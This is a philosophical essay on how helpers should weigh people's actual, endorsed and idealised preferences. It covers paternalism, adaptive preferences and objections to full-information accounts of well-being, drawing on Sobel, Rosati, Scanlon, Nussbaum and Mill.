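Sharing ends can also go too far. *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001) argues that someone who gives another person's will unconditional authority undermines her responsibility for herself and her capacity for fully reciprocal relationships. If a husband and wife both deferred like this, neither would have any ends for the other to share. Extreme deference is also a problem for outsiders who want to help, because a woman may sincerely approve of having no money of her own, but only because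 her husband prefers it. The paper connects responsibility for oneself with a readiness to answer to other people, so a friend might ask her why she approves and see whether she can give any reason besides his wishes.

Rivera (2011), in *Harmful Beneficence*, argues that helping someone achieve an end that is clearly her own can still damage her free agency, especially if she depends heavily on the helper. The helper's methods may affect resources she will need for later choices or undermine her ability to deliberate and choose. For example, a father might pay his adult daughter's rent on condition that she clears every career decision with him. She gets the flat she wanted, but after a few years she may find it hard to decide anything without him, and she could object to how he helped even though she is glad of the flat.

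### When a person disagrees with her informed counterpart

A helper who relies on endorsement can usually ask the recipient, whereas one who relies on idealised preference has to work out what the recipient's imaginary, informed counterpart would want. But the recipient may give one answer before the help and another afterwards. The counterpart's job is only to compare possible outcomes and recommend something. The recipient can also disown the desire that the helper is trying to satisfy or, like the daughter with the flat, welcome a result but reject the process that led to it.

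Suppose Marta needs an operation and refuses a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. She understands the medicine, knows she may die, and has thought about the question for years. Suppose also that she is wrong about what God forbids. Her surgeon could give her blood while she is unconscious, and she would never find out.

A fully informed Marta would know that the transfusion breaks no divine command, and she would want the real Marta to have it. Sobel's defence of idealisation seems to apply here too, because Marta refuses blood in order to obey God, and God hasn't asked her to refuse it. But the real Marta has considered the transfusion and rejected it. The surgeon also can't hope that she will approve afterwards, because she won't know she was given blood.

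The woman who reaches for the petrol and tonic will thank the friend who stops her as soon as he tells her what was in the glass, so both standards support stopping her. Marta, by contrast, will say the surgeon is mistaken if he tells her that God permits transfusions. A surgeon who respects her endorsement can keep arguing for as long as she will listen, but he can't make the decision for her.

The surgeon also has to rely on his own opinion about what God forbids to work out what the fully informed Marta wants. A surgeon who shared Marta's faith would use the same method and conclude that the fully informed Marta still refuses the blood. Whenever a helper and a recipient disagree about a relevant fact, the helper will base his estimate of the recipient's informed preference on his own view of that fact. In this case the surgeon happens to be right. If he defers to Marta, she may die because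 of her mistaken belief, and a defender of informed preferences could fairly object that deferring is a strange way to take her side.

Marta's case supports endorsement more clearly as a limit on what the surgeon may do than as an account of what is best for her, because she can have the right to decide and still decide badly. Helpers also sometimes have to guess what a person would endorse. If Marta arrives unconscious, the surgeon should predict what she would approve of given her belief about God, rather than what she would approve of if she had lost it.

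### Help that creates its own approval

Billy may be glad of either present, but his grandmother didn't choose one in order to make him glad of her choice. Another helper could act for that reason. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so over his lifetime he will get more of what he wants. We can add that he would never want to change back.

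Suppose a helper slips the pill into Arneson's coffee. Afterwards he remembers Sam, doesn't miss him, and thanks the helper. Nobody has deceived him about his life. If a person's good is the sum of his satisfied desires, she has benefited him as long as the gains outweigh the loss of his old attachments. But she treated his love for Sam as something to get rid of, as Watson's troubled man treats his sexual desires, even though it was among the things he valued most. John Rawls objected in 1982 that theories of this kind turn people into "bare persons", who are ready to drop any attachment if another promises more satisfaction overall. Dorsey thinks even choosing to take such a pill can be a mistake. In his example, a pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut, and now can, would be imprudent to take a pill that made her content to stay on Earth.

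One could reply that the pill doesn't benefit Arneson because the man who wakes up the next day is somebody else. But people fall out of love without becoming somebody else, and a weaker pill could remove only his attachment to Sam. One could also deny that anyone can compare a life lived with the old desires to a life lived with the new ones. Arneson points out that, in that case, if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for his sake, which is hard to believe.

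The pill is a serious problem for anyone who judges help by whether the recipient later approves of it, because Arneson will approve afterwards whether the helper gives him the pill or leaves him alone.

A natural response is to require approval both before and after. Arneson rejects the pill beforehand, so the helper may not give it to him. The requirement still allows some pills that remove a desire. A woman who longs for children she can't have might want the longing gone, ask for a pill, and be grateful for it later. The requirement also rightly supports warning Arneson if he is about to swallow his pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since he would want the warning now and be glad of it afterwards. A rule based only on the attitudes he would have if nobody intervened would give us no reason to warn him, because without a warning he would soon be happily watching television.

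But suppose Arneson has already swallowed the pill, and Sam begs a doctor to give him an antidote in secret. Arneson doesn't want the antidote now, but afterwards he would be grateful to have his old life back. The pill followed the same pattern. If refusal is enough to rule out the pill, it also rules out the antidote, so the requirement protects whatever attachments a person has now, however he got them. The doctor could instead rely on what Arneson wanted before he took the pill, but then we have to decide how far back to look.

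Franklin-Hall describes a Ms. Bell, who is giving her belongings away to neighbours and friends and enjoying it very much. Her daughter Claire knows that keeping these things in the family once meant a lot to her mother, but when Claire reminds her, Ms. Bell tends to make a joke and change the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether her former values still have any bearing on what is good for her. If Claire helps with the packing, her mother will approve both the day before and the day after, but years ago the idea would have upset her. Requiring Ms. Bell's approval before and after the help therefore doesn't settle whether her earlier values count.

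Asking whether people endorse help "after" they receive it is just as vague, because their views can keep changing. A smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes may approve on Sunday, be furious on Tuesday and be grateful by Christmas. A small child who starts piano lessons has no considered view for her parents to consult beforehand, and if she grows up to love music, the lessons will be part of the reason.

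The requirement can also be too permissive. Watson suggests that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy to like the lives they will lead, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt's account requires. If so, they approve of each pleasure both before and after it, and the requirement is met because the conditioning began early enough. Watson admits in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own account, since conditioning can shape what people value as well as what they want. The same worry arises about people who learn to want little because they have little, and about any procedure of reflection that would lead people to approve of it whatever it did to them.

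A helper can still learn something from approval that the recipient might have withheld. Many children hate the piano and say so for years, so a grown pianist's thanks are some evidence that the lessons did her good, even though the lessons helped produce that gratitude. Arneson's thanks are no evidence, because the pill guarantees them. But the helper then has to judge which influences leave a person able to object. She can't settle that by asking for the person's approval, because she doesn't yet know whether she can trust it.

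## Helping people according to one's own view of what is good

A helper who can't tell whether to trust a recipient's approval has to rely on her own judgement. Many helpers do so from the start. They try to give the recipient what they think is good for him, and they treat his wants as evidence of what that is rather than as instructions. Billy's grandmother could take this approach without being bossy. She might ask what he enjoys and how he spends his weekends, and still buy the wildflower guide because she thinks it will do him more good than an Xbox.

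Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gives an argument she could use. He thinks people hardly ever see their own desires as reasons. A man asked why he wants to speak good French will mention the novels or his cousins in Lyon, not the fact that he wants to. Scanlon allows that if the man would want to learn French once he fully appreciated what it would add to his life, then learning it would probably be good for him. But he doubts that the desire is what makes it good. The novels and the cousins were reasons already, and the desire is only how the man would respond once he appreciated them. A grandmother who thinks about what plants have to offer Billy is thinking about the same things an informed Billy would.

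A subjectivist will ask why the novels are a reason for this man but not for his brother, who can't stand fiction. The obvious answer is that only this man cares about novels, which makes the reason depend on desire again. Scanlon's argument is therefore more convincing for things that seem worth having whether or not a person cares about them. He had written about some of these things two decades earlier.

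### Food and the monument

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asked how we should compare what different people stand to gain or lose from an action. He called a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, so by a subjective standard his claim to help with the monument should be at least as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon thought his claim to help with food is stronger. Strangers who would feel obliged to feed him wouldn't feel obliged to help him build the monument. The food is more *urgent*, and its urgency doesn't depend on how much he wants it.

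Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he may have an even stronger reason to try, but other people have very little reason to care whether he reaches the top. This seems right about strangers but less convincing about his friends, who may care a good deal because he does.

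Suppose a charity has £20 a week to spend on the monument builder. He asks for cash to buy stone. The charity sends groceries instead, and he sells them to a neighbour for £12 and buys less stone. Urgency explains why the charity chose him over a well-fed man who wants to build an equally expensive monument. But it doesn't follow that groceries are the best way to help him, because Scanlon was writing about the strength of people's claims on each other, and a person can have a strong claim to food and still prefer something else. The charity can reply that it raised the money to relieve hunger, and that if this man won't eat the groceries, someone else will. That is a good reply for a helper who acts because of a need, but Billy's grandmother can't use it, because Billy doesn't need either present.

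It is also hard to say what makes an interest urgent. Scanlon called the reasons for an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, someone might say that food is urgent because people agree to give it priority, and that they should agree because it is urgent.

Wisniewski (2011), in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, looks for a better foundation in nature and then in convention. Health might be urgent by nature, since people must be alive and fairly healthy to pursue anything. But this requires a definition of health that doesn't already contain a value judgement. Christopher Boorse defined health as statistically typical functioning for an organism's age, sex and race. A heavy drinker's liver, however, may function typically for a heavy drinker. Following a critique by Elselijn Kingma, Wisniewski concludes that only a value judgement can explain why heavy drinkers are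 the wrong comparison group. He thinks convention also fails as a foundation, because societies are never unanimous and he sees no reason for a dissenter to accept the majority's list of urgent needs, except perhaps fear of punishment.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants to derive urgency from facts that involve no values. A realist doesn't need to do that, and can simply hold that hunger is bad for people.

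By 1996 Scanlon was arguing that the measures of well-being people use in moral argument depend on what people owe each other. Rawls's measure, for example, covers income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect, because he thought social institutions were responsible for providing these. Two people can do equally well by this measure even if one is far happier and more successful. A city council can therefore run a food bank without taking a view on religion or the value of building monuments. A grandmother who wants her grandchild's whole life to go well needs a fuller view of what is good for the child.

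### When deprivation shapes what people want

The monument builder may have had every chance to want something else, but other people want little because they have never been able to get much. A helper who considers only what they want will give them little.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster modeled this on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. This differs from deliberately talking oneself out of an infatuation. Other writers use the term *adaptive preferences* more broadly, for preferences people form in response to poor options, including options they have lived with since childhood.

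Amartya Sen thought that such adaptation made people's satisfaction a poor guide to how they were doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. A doctor who relied on these answers would have treated mostly men. The survey recorded only what people said about their health, so it is indirect evidence about their preferences.

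In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, meaning things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. Vasanti, one of the women Nussbaum writes about, stayed in an abusive marriage for years. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now has firm views about her right to bodily integrity. If a helper had asked her what she wanted before she left, she might not have mentioned the violence.

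Nussbaum tries to limit the paternalism in her proposal by promoting capabilities rather than particular uses of them. A woman should be able to eat well, for example, but she may fast if she likes. Nussbaum acknowledges that this doesn't make her list of capabilities neutral, because its idea of choice involves a kind of critical reasoning that many people don't use in their lives.

A defender of preferences can reply that many of these cases don't require a list. A woman with no income may stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless, but that doesn't mean she would prefer staying to having a safe flat and a job. A helper who respects her preferences would offer her the flat. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often regarded attitudes like hers as rational, free and true to her identity. The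 respondents could be right about her and still think she needs better options.

The reply doesn't cover a woman who has a real alternative and still doesn't want it. Serene Khader's account is meant for such harder cases. She calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might be given up after the person scrutinised it and lived in better conditions. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, public institutions should respond through "deliberative perfectionism", promoting flourishing in a culturally sensitive way that respects women's agency and aims at their own deeply held desires to flourish.

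On Khader's account, a helper can use her own view of flourishing to decide which preferences to question. But if the woman being helped kept her preference through every discussion and every improvement in her circumstances, it would be hard to claim that she might give it up. Khader's position is therefore close to the idealised-preference standard, except that it relies on real changes in the woman's life instead of an imaginary advisor.

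Critics of the concept of adaptive preferences say it is disrespectful to tell people that their preferences are merely adaptive. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, responds by judging the options a person had rather than the one she preferred. If a woman who keeps house could just as easily have become a surveyor, nobody needs to question her choice, but if keeping house was all she could do, the lack of alternatives is the problem. This approach is more respectful, but it gives a helper no grounds for criticising a bad choice among good options.

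### What one should want for someone one cares about

Stephen Darwall argued in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) that what is good for a person is what someone who cares about him should want for him, for his sake. A helper who sets aside what people want may seem to be ignoring their point of view, but on Darwall's theory their welfare depends on the point of view of someone who cares about them.

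Suppose a severely depressed man thinks he is worthless. He may agree that a hot meal and a walk would do him good but see no reason to have either, because he doesn't care what happens to him. If his informed advisor shares his self-loathing, the advisor won't recommend them. But a friend who cares about him has a reason to want them for him. The theory is also plausible in the case of the father who dies so that the insurance money can pay for his sons' education. Someone who cares about the father should want him to have a long life, even though he would rather give it up.

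Darwall's theory fits well with Scanlon's view that people have surprisingly little use for the concept of well-being when thinking about their own lives. For example, a woman deciding whether to become a vet thinks about the animals and the night calls, while her mother worries about her well-being.

Darwall thought he could identify care without already knowing what welfare is, because he saw care as an ordinary emotion, like the concern most people feel on seeing a child in danger. But it is not clear that he could, because wanting something "for someone's sake" is hard to explain except as wanting it because it would be good for that person.

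People who care about someone want more for him than his welfare. A mother may want her son to confess to a theft, even though he'll lose his job and would otherwise never be caught. If she ought to want this out of care for him, Darwall has to count the confession as good for him, which is at least surprising.

Darwall's definition doesn't specify what the helper should want, either. He added that the best lives consist of activities in which people appreciate things of real worth, which would suit a grandmother who is fond of wildflowers. But someone could accept his definition and reject this further claim.

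Darwall also distinguished care from respect. Parents can mostly overrule a toddler who won't eat broccoli. Doing the same to their forty-year-old daughter would be disrespectful, even though broccoli is still good for her.

### The man who plants apple trees

A realist grandmother can claim to be acting on a truth that Billy has missed, whereas a subjectivist one has only her own attitudes to go on. She is like a Johnny Appleseed, the American famous for planting apple trees, who goes from farm to farm offering to help and plants apple trees even though the farmers would all rather have cherries. He isn't doing it for money, and most of the farmers are glad to have an apple tree rather than no tree. But he plants apple trees because he is the sort of person who values them, and they don't make a farm better by any standard that the farmers are bound to accept.

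A subjectivist who gives people pleasure or knowledge when they would rather have something else is in the same position. She won't see it that way at the time, because she thinks of pleasure as good for people rather than as something she happens to like giving them.

She can accept the comparison and still think she should go on helping in this way. If she instead served every preference that people would have on reflection, her actions would depend entirely on which preferences happened to exist. If enough beings in distant places wanted paperclips badly enough, she would have to build paperclip factories with resources that could have saved lives, and she would see no point in what she was doing. She would also still be acting on her own will, since subjectivism does not require her to serve all preferences equally and she would be doing so by choice.

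Recipients also lose less in practice than the comparison suggests. Most people want to be healthy, to enjoy themselves and to have friends, so a helper who offers these things will rarely disappoint them by much. She can also give a lot of weight to what recipients want, and often buy an Xbox for someone who wants one.

### Paternalism

Paternalism, in the usual sense, is interfering with someone against his will for his own good. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that a competent adult's own good is never enough to justify forcing him to do anything, though others may reason or plead with him. One of Mill's reasons was that people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go. Outsiders rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit the case, so they will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill also thought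 it valuable for a person to live in his own way because it is his own, even if another way would be better.

A calculation illustrates the first reason. Suppose one of two options is better for the recipient. He would pick it 80 per cent of the time, the helper would pick it 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The helper alone is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of cases, and the recipient alone in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent. So when they disagree, the helper is right in only 14 of 38 cases, or about 37 per cent, even though she is usually right overall.

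The result favours her if she is the more reliable of the two, as a doctor often is about drugs. She is less likely to be the better judge of what sort of life suits him, especially since people tend to project their own values onto others. The calculation also assumes a right answer that doesn't depend on either person's opinion. A realist who is confident about what is good therefore has particular reason to take Mill's warning seriously.

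Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means stopping a person from harming himself when his choice isn't voluntary enough, perhaps because he is drunk or badly misinformed, or delaying him until someone can find out whether it is. Hard paternalism means overriding fully voluntary choices. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and defended soft paternalism, which he thought hardly deserved to be called paternalism. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, Mill would let him.

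The man's own aims justify pulling him back, so the passer-by doesn't need to rely on his own view of a good life. A helper's view of the good makes more difference in hard cases, such as when Marta refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons after years of thought. Acting on the helper's view is also most difficult to defend in these cases.

Most help, though, doesn't involve force. Billy's grandmother takes nothing from him by buying the guide, so Mill's principle doesn't forbid it. But Seana Shiffrin argues that refusing to help can be paternalistic, as when a man won't help his friend put up shelves because he thinks she ought to learn to manage by herself. He substitutes his judgement for hers on something that is hers to decide. If Shiffrin is right, choosing the guide might be mildly paternalistic too, depending on how much say Billy should have over his presents.

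### Giving the recipient more say

A helper could keep her own view of what is good but offer people only things that they also want. Suppose Billy's birthday list starts with the Xbox and has a wildflower guide in ninth place. His grandmother buys him the guide, and he is pleased with it, but her ranking still decided which present he got. This rule also gives up what made the argument from adaptive preferences attractive. If a girl has learned not to want an education, a helper who follows the rule can't offer her one until something else changes her mind.

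One could also count autonomy among the things that are good for people. Wisniewski supports this with the case of a mother who forces a pill on her extremely fastidious child to make his desires easier to satisfy. He thinks this is wrong because it changes the child's mind in a way the child can't accept or reject, unlike teaching or persuasion. He concludes that living by one's own judgment is an objective part of well-being. But he also says that whether a person should take such a pill himself depends on whether he minds giving up his present aims. This makes it unclear why autonomy would be good for someone who doesn't care about it.

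Deciding how much autonomy should count is also difficult. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences he liked. Suppose a helper values both pleasure and autonomy, and the recipient is adamant that he doesn't want to enter the machine. If autonomy is just one good among others, enough pleasure will outweigh it, and she should push him in. If autonomy outweighs everything else, she will always defer to his autonomous choices, and her views about other goods will matter only when he hasn't made up his mind. She might even have to restrict his autonomy now to give him more of it later, for instance by locking up his cigarettes until he has beaten the addiction.

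A helper avoids this last problem if she respects autonomy as a limit on what she may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes a mother who thinks her adult son would benefit from her advice, but says nothing because she doesn't think it is her place. The entry calls her restraint moral rather than altruistic, because she isn't holding back for his good. A helper who follows her example gives up the idea that she should always do what is best for the recipient, and has to accept that he may decide badly.

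The helper could also look for people who want what she has to offer. Johnny Appleseed could visit farmers who like apples, as a piano teacher takes pupils who want to learn the piano. Then nobody has to accept something he wanted less. She is still impartial in one sense, because she will give the same things to anyone who wants them. But people with unusual wants will get less help from her, however badly off they are. Many helpers also can't choose whom they help. A surgeon on call can't choose to treat a patient who accepts transfusions instead of Marta. Billy's grandmother may know another child who would love a wildflower guide, but she needs a birthday present for Billy.

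## Whether a fully informed version of a person can be described

Billy's grandmother could rely less on her own view if she knew what a fully informed Billy would want. This kind of knowledge seems easy to get in the case of Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of the thirsty traveller, because we can picture him as Lonnie knowing a few more facts about his own body.

A fully informed version of a person is much harder to describe when the choice is between whole lives. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to enter a convent or open a restaurant with her sister. A friend will lend her money for the restaurant if that is what she would want with full information. The informed Nadia has to know what forty years of prayer and forty years of running a kitchen are like, and her opinion still has to count as Nadia's.

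Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. He later defended subjectivists against Enoch, but the two positions are compatible, because it can make sense to want accurate information about one's options even if nobody could have all of it.

### Knowing a life from the inside

Sobel held that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them. Nadia can read the convent's timetable and talk to the nuns, but she may still not know how the silence feels after ten years.

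Suppose the informed Nadia lives through every life open to her, one after another, and remembers them all. Her memories of the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. A nun who entered the convent at eighteen may be content partly because she has never known anything else. Nadia can't find out what that contentment is like after forty years working in a restaurant, because she will keep comparing the two lives.

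She could instead lose her memories before each new life and get them all back at the end. Each life would then feel as it should while she lived it. But she would have to judge them all afterwards from memory, and suddenly remembering a nun's contentment is very different from feeling it. Sobel added that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a mind that could survive this might be too unlike Nadia's for its judgments to count as hers.

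*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the responses to it, describes a reply from Anton Tupa's 2006 dissertation. Tupa denied that the informed person needs to take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it, and thought that knowing facts that can be stated is enough. This is right for some choices. Nadia can turn down a life of constant migraines without trying it. A full description of the convent could also include the fact that she would come to love it. But she would still have to decide how much that future love should count now, and her informed preference was supposed to settle that.

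Another proposal asks the informed person only how good each life felt. She compares the lives in pairs, giving two points to the one that felt better, or one point to each if she can't tell. Suppose she can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but can tell that X felt better than Z. Then X scores three points, Y two and Z one, so she gets a ranking even though she couldn't notice some of the differences. Her own values don't affect the result, because how good a life felt is a fact about that life, and anyone who lived it should give the same report. This answers much of Sobel's argument, but it replaces the question of which life she would prefer with the question of which felt best. The life that felt best might be a cruel one that Nadia would hate to lead, and a friend who followed the ranking would be promoting her pleasure rather than serving her preferences.

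A third option, which Sobel himself describes in later work, is to avoid comparing lives directly. Heathwood's theory, for example, scores each life by the desires within it, so no one has to grasp two lives at once. But it is a theory of welfare, so the friend can't use it to work out what Nadia would want for her sister. It also seems to favour whichever life would give Nadia desires that are easy to satisfy, which was the problem with Arneson's pill.

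*Against utilitarianism* also points out that Sobel's argument depends on requiring the informed judge never to make a mistake. Ordinary comparisons don't meet that standard. People can say which of two holidays they enjoyed more even after forgetting most of both. Whether the requirement is fair depends on what role the judge's preferences play. If they *make* one life better for Nadia than another, errors in the judge's memory are a serious problem, because there is no further fact to correct them against. If they are only evidence of what would help Nadia, they can be as rough as other evidence.

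Sobel's objection therefore seems to succeed against full information as a definition of a person's good, at least for choices between very different lives. It is a much weaker objection to giving people more information. Nadia's friend could still suggest that she spend a month in the convent and a month in a kitchen before she decides.

### Informed selves who disagree

Sobel also argued that a person has too many informed selves. Nadia might care about different things at twenty and at sixty, so the same information might leave her with different preferences at each age. Choosing one self's preferences over the others' seems arbitrary, but combining them requires some way of weighing them against each other.

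crazy88 and a co-author, writing on the forum LessWrong about how an AI might work out what a person values, suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. It would contain many versions of Nadia, who develop from different starting points and then vote and trade with each other. No member has to live every life, so none of them needs amnesia. The price, as they acknowledge, is that no member can compare her own life with all the others. If most of the lives open to Nadia would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random might also be mostly mad.

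One reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* reasonably asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles how to weigh the good of different people. But a defender of the theory doesn't have to pick a winner every time. One response in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism* is that if some informed selves recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for that person. We don't reject the word "bald" because it has unclear cases, and a theory of someone's good may have them too. This is a good answer as long as the selves agree fairly often, but if they don't, it gives Nadia's friend no advice.

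Sobel also objects that an informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead. A brilliant mathematician who learns that an injury is about to destroy most of her abilities may say she would rather die, even if she would go on to enjoy her life. An advisor who has known far richer lives than Lonnie's might feel the same way about being Lonnie. He would be reacting to the contrast with those lives, and his reaction would be little evidence of how good Lonnie's life is for Lonnie.

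Readers of the LessWrong essay offered two answers. One was that the advisor would recommend raising Lonnie to the advisor's level rather than killing him. But Lonnie's friends can't do that, and the advisor has to choose between the options they have. The other answer is more promising. It draws on the finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An advisor without this habit, who also knew exactly how Lonnie experiences his own life, wouldn't see that life as a loss.

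This answer deals with the mathematician's reaction, but an advisor could still calmly think that a life like Lonnie's isn't worth having. The answer also involves changing how Lonnie evaluates things, on the ground that one of his habits is a mistake, so somebody has to decide which of his habits are mistakes.

### Whether the informed person speaks for the original

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Nadia's attachment to her sister, for example, may depend on her having known only a few people well. If she remembered loving ten thousand sisters in ten thousand lives, it is hard to say what she would feel about this one.

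*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) centres on this problem. People's traits affect how they appreciate a life, and some traits make certain lives hard to appreciate. A devout woman remembering a secular life may notice mainly that God was missing from it, whereas a sceptic with the same memories may notice how free she felt. If the informed Nadia keeps her present traits, they will affect how she remembers each life. If she loses them and views every life with detachment, it isn't clear that she has a point of view from which to prefer any.

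It also isn't clear why Nadia should care what such a person wants. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the article, Rosati thought that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Loeb (1995) says in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that without this connection, people would have little reason to take an interest in their own good. Theories of informed preference were meant to preserve the connection, but the advisor may become less like the person she advises as she gets more information.

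In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defended these theories against Rosati, who had objected that they identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's ideals may conflict with her current motives, as when Nadia is impatient but wishes she were more patient. Beaulieu replied that an ideal is itself one of a person's motives, so the informed Nadia starts with that wish and can take it into account. He also thought that a good enough memory would let her appreciate very different viewpoints.

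The reply about ideals seems right to the extent that Nadia has ideals that bear on the choice. The reply about memory only partly succeeds. Nadia doesn't have to appreciate the convent and the restaurant simultaneously to compare them, just as people easily compare chocolate and strawberry without fully tasting both at once. But people judge both flavours with the same palate, whereas a devout Nadia and a sceptical one could remember both lives perfectly and still rank them differently. We can't ask the informed Nadia which ranking is right without first deciding how devout she is. Rosati's objection is therefore strongest when the choice is about what sort of person to become.

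### The same facts in different forms

David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that "all the facts" doesn't specify what goes through a person's mind. The same facts can appear in a diagram, a table of figures or a film, and each form may move a person differently. Brandt wanted people to confront the facts vividly, but several presentations can be equally accurate and vivid.

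The patient who no longer wants knee surgery after watching a film of it might have gone ahead if the surgeon had shown her a diagram of the same procedure instead. Sobel's later defence of idealisation gives no reason to prefer the film or the diagram, because both show the operation as it really is.

Showing her both doesn't remove the difficulty, because she may see the film last and still be thinking about it when she decides. The possibility that the order of information affects a person's final values is called path dependence. Velleman also argued that nobody can know everything, so a person would have to change before she could. Many changes might make this possible, and they might leave her wanting different things.

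Velleman's point doesn't affect Lonnie, who would want water whether he learned from a doctor or a leaflet that he was dehydrated. The patient's choice may also become stable once she has imagined walking on a good knee for a year. But a defender of full information has to hope that most choices are this stable. Where the presentation changes the choice, someone must decide how to present the facts, and a surgeon who hopes the patient will agree has a reason to prefer the diagram.

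### A brain the size of a galaxy

No human brain could hold every fact about every life a person might lead, let alone every other relevant fact, so one thought experiment gives a man called Joe a brain as big as a galaxy. But philosophers who write about fully informed people usually picture someone rather like themselves who has read and travelled more.

The enlarged Joe describes the world he would most like to create. Light bounces in elaborate patterns between countless microscopic mirrors, which are computing something the ordinary Joe has no concept for. The enlarged Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, which appeals to him much more. His enlarged self tells him very seriously that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

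If what is valuable for Joe is whatever he would want with full information, the enlarged Joe is right by definition. But the ordinary Joe could reasonably wonder whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or has just become alien to him. He can't check the mirrors the way a patient can check a doctor's prescription. A patient may not follow the doctor's chemistry, but they both want her to get well, and she can see whether the pills work. Joe's enlarged self is telling him what to aim at, rather than how to achieve an aim they share.

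Unlike a subjectivist who relies on full information, a realist can at least say what Joe is unsure about. On the realist's view, the mirrors are either valuable or not, and a mind the size of a galaxy may be better placed to tell.

She might point out that small children can't understand adults either. A toddler who hates having his teeth brushed has no idea why his adult self will be glad of it, but his parents rightly take the adult's view seriously. The comparison helps her less than it seems to, because the toddler will become the adult who has to live with those teeth, whereas nobody is going to become the enlarged Joe.

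We can imagine adding knowledge and intelligence to an ant until it became a godlike mind, but it would be strange to say that this mind's preferences showed what was good for the ant. Similarly, when a vet and a family decide whether to put down an old dog, they ask whether he is in pain and whether he still enjoys his walks, not what he would want if he were far more intelligent.

Unlike dogs, people ask themselves what they would think if they knew more, and they often recognise the answer as their own. This gives us a reason to respect the preferences a person would have after learning a few more facts. If Alfred dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, he can see why a version of himself who knew this would stop worrying about its happiness. The reason gets weaker as the informed person becomes harder to recognise. If the informed Joe has a brain the size of a galaxy, the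 reason may not be much stronger in his case than in the dog's.

### The rational agent inside

A fully informed version of a person would be easier to describe if the person's ultimate aims were stored somewhere in their head. If engineers wrote "make paperclips" into the part of a robot's program that fixes its goals, they could give the robot any amount of knowledge and check that the goal hadn't changed. As far as anyone knows, people aren't built like this. They have a mixture of habits, feelings and beliefs about what matters, and the informed version was supposed to turn that mixture into a consistent set of preferences.

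Economists have had a similar dispute. They traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfied the preferences people showed in their choices. Psychologists then found that choices often change with details that shouldn't matter. Many economists responded by treating the inconsistencies as errors and trying to reconstruct what people would choose without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, wrote that people would change some of their choices if they had complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and no lack of willpower.

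Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They saw no good evidence that such an agent exists.

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose a man takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He needn't have made any mistake in reasoning, because he may just want cake more when it is in front of him. Imagining him reasoning perfectly is supposed to reveal his real preference, but he couldn't work out by logic alone whether to prefer cake or fruit. Removing all the psychology that makes his wants depend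 on what he sees may also remove the wants themselves.

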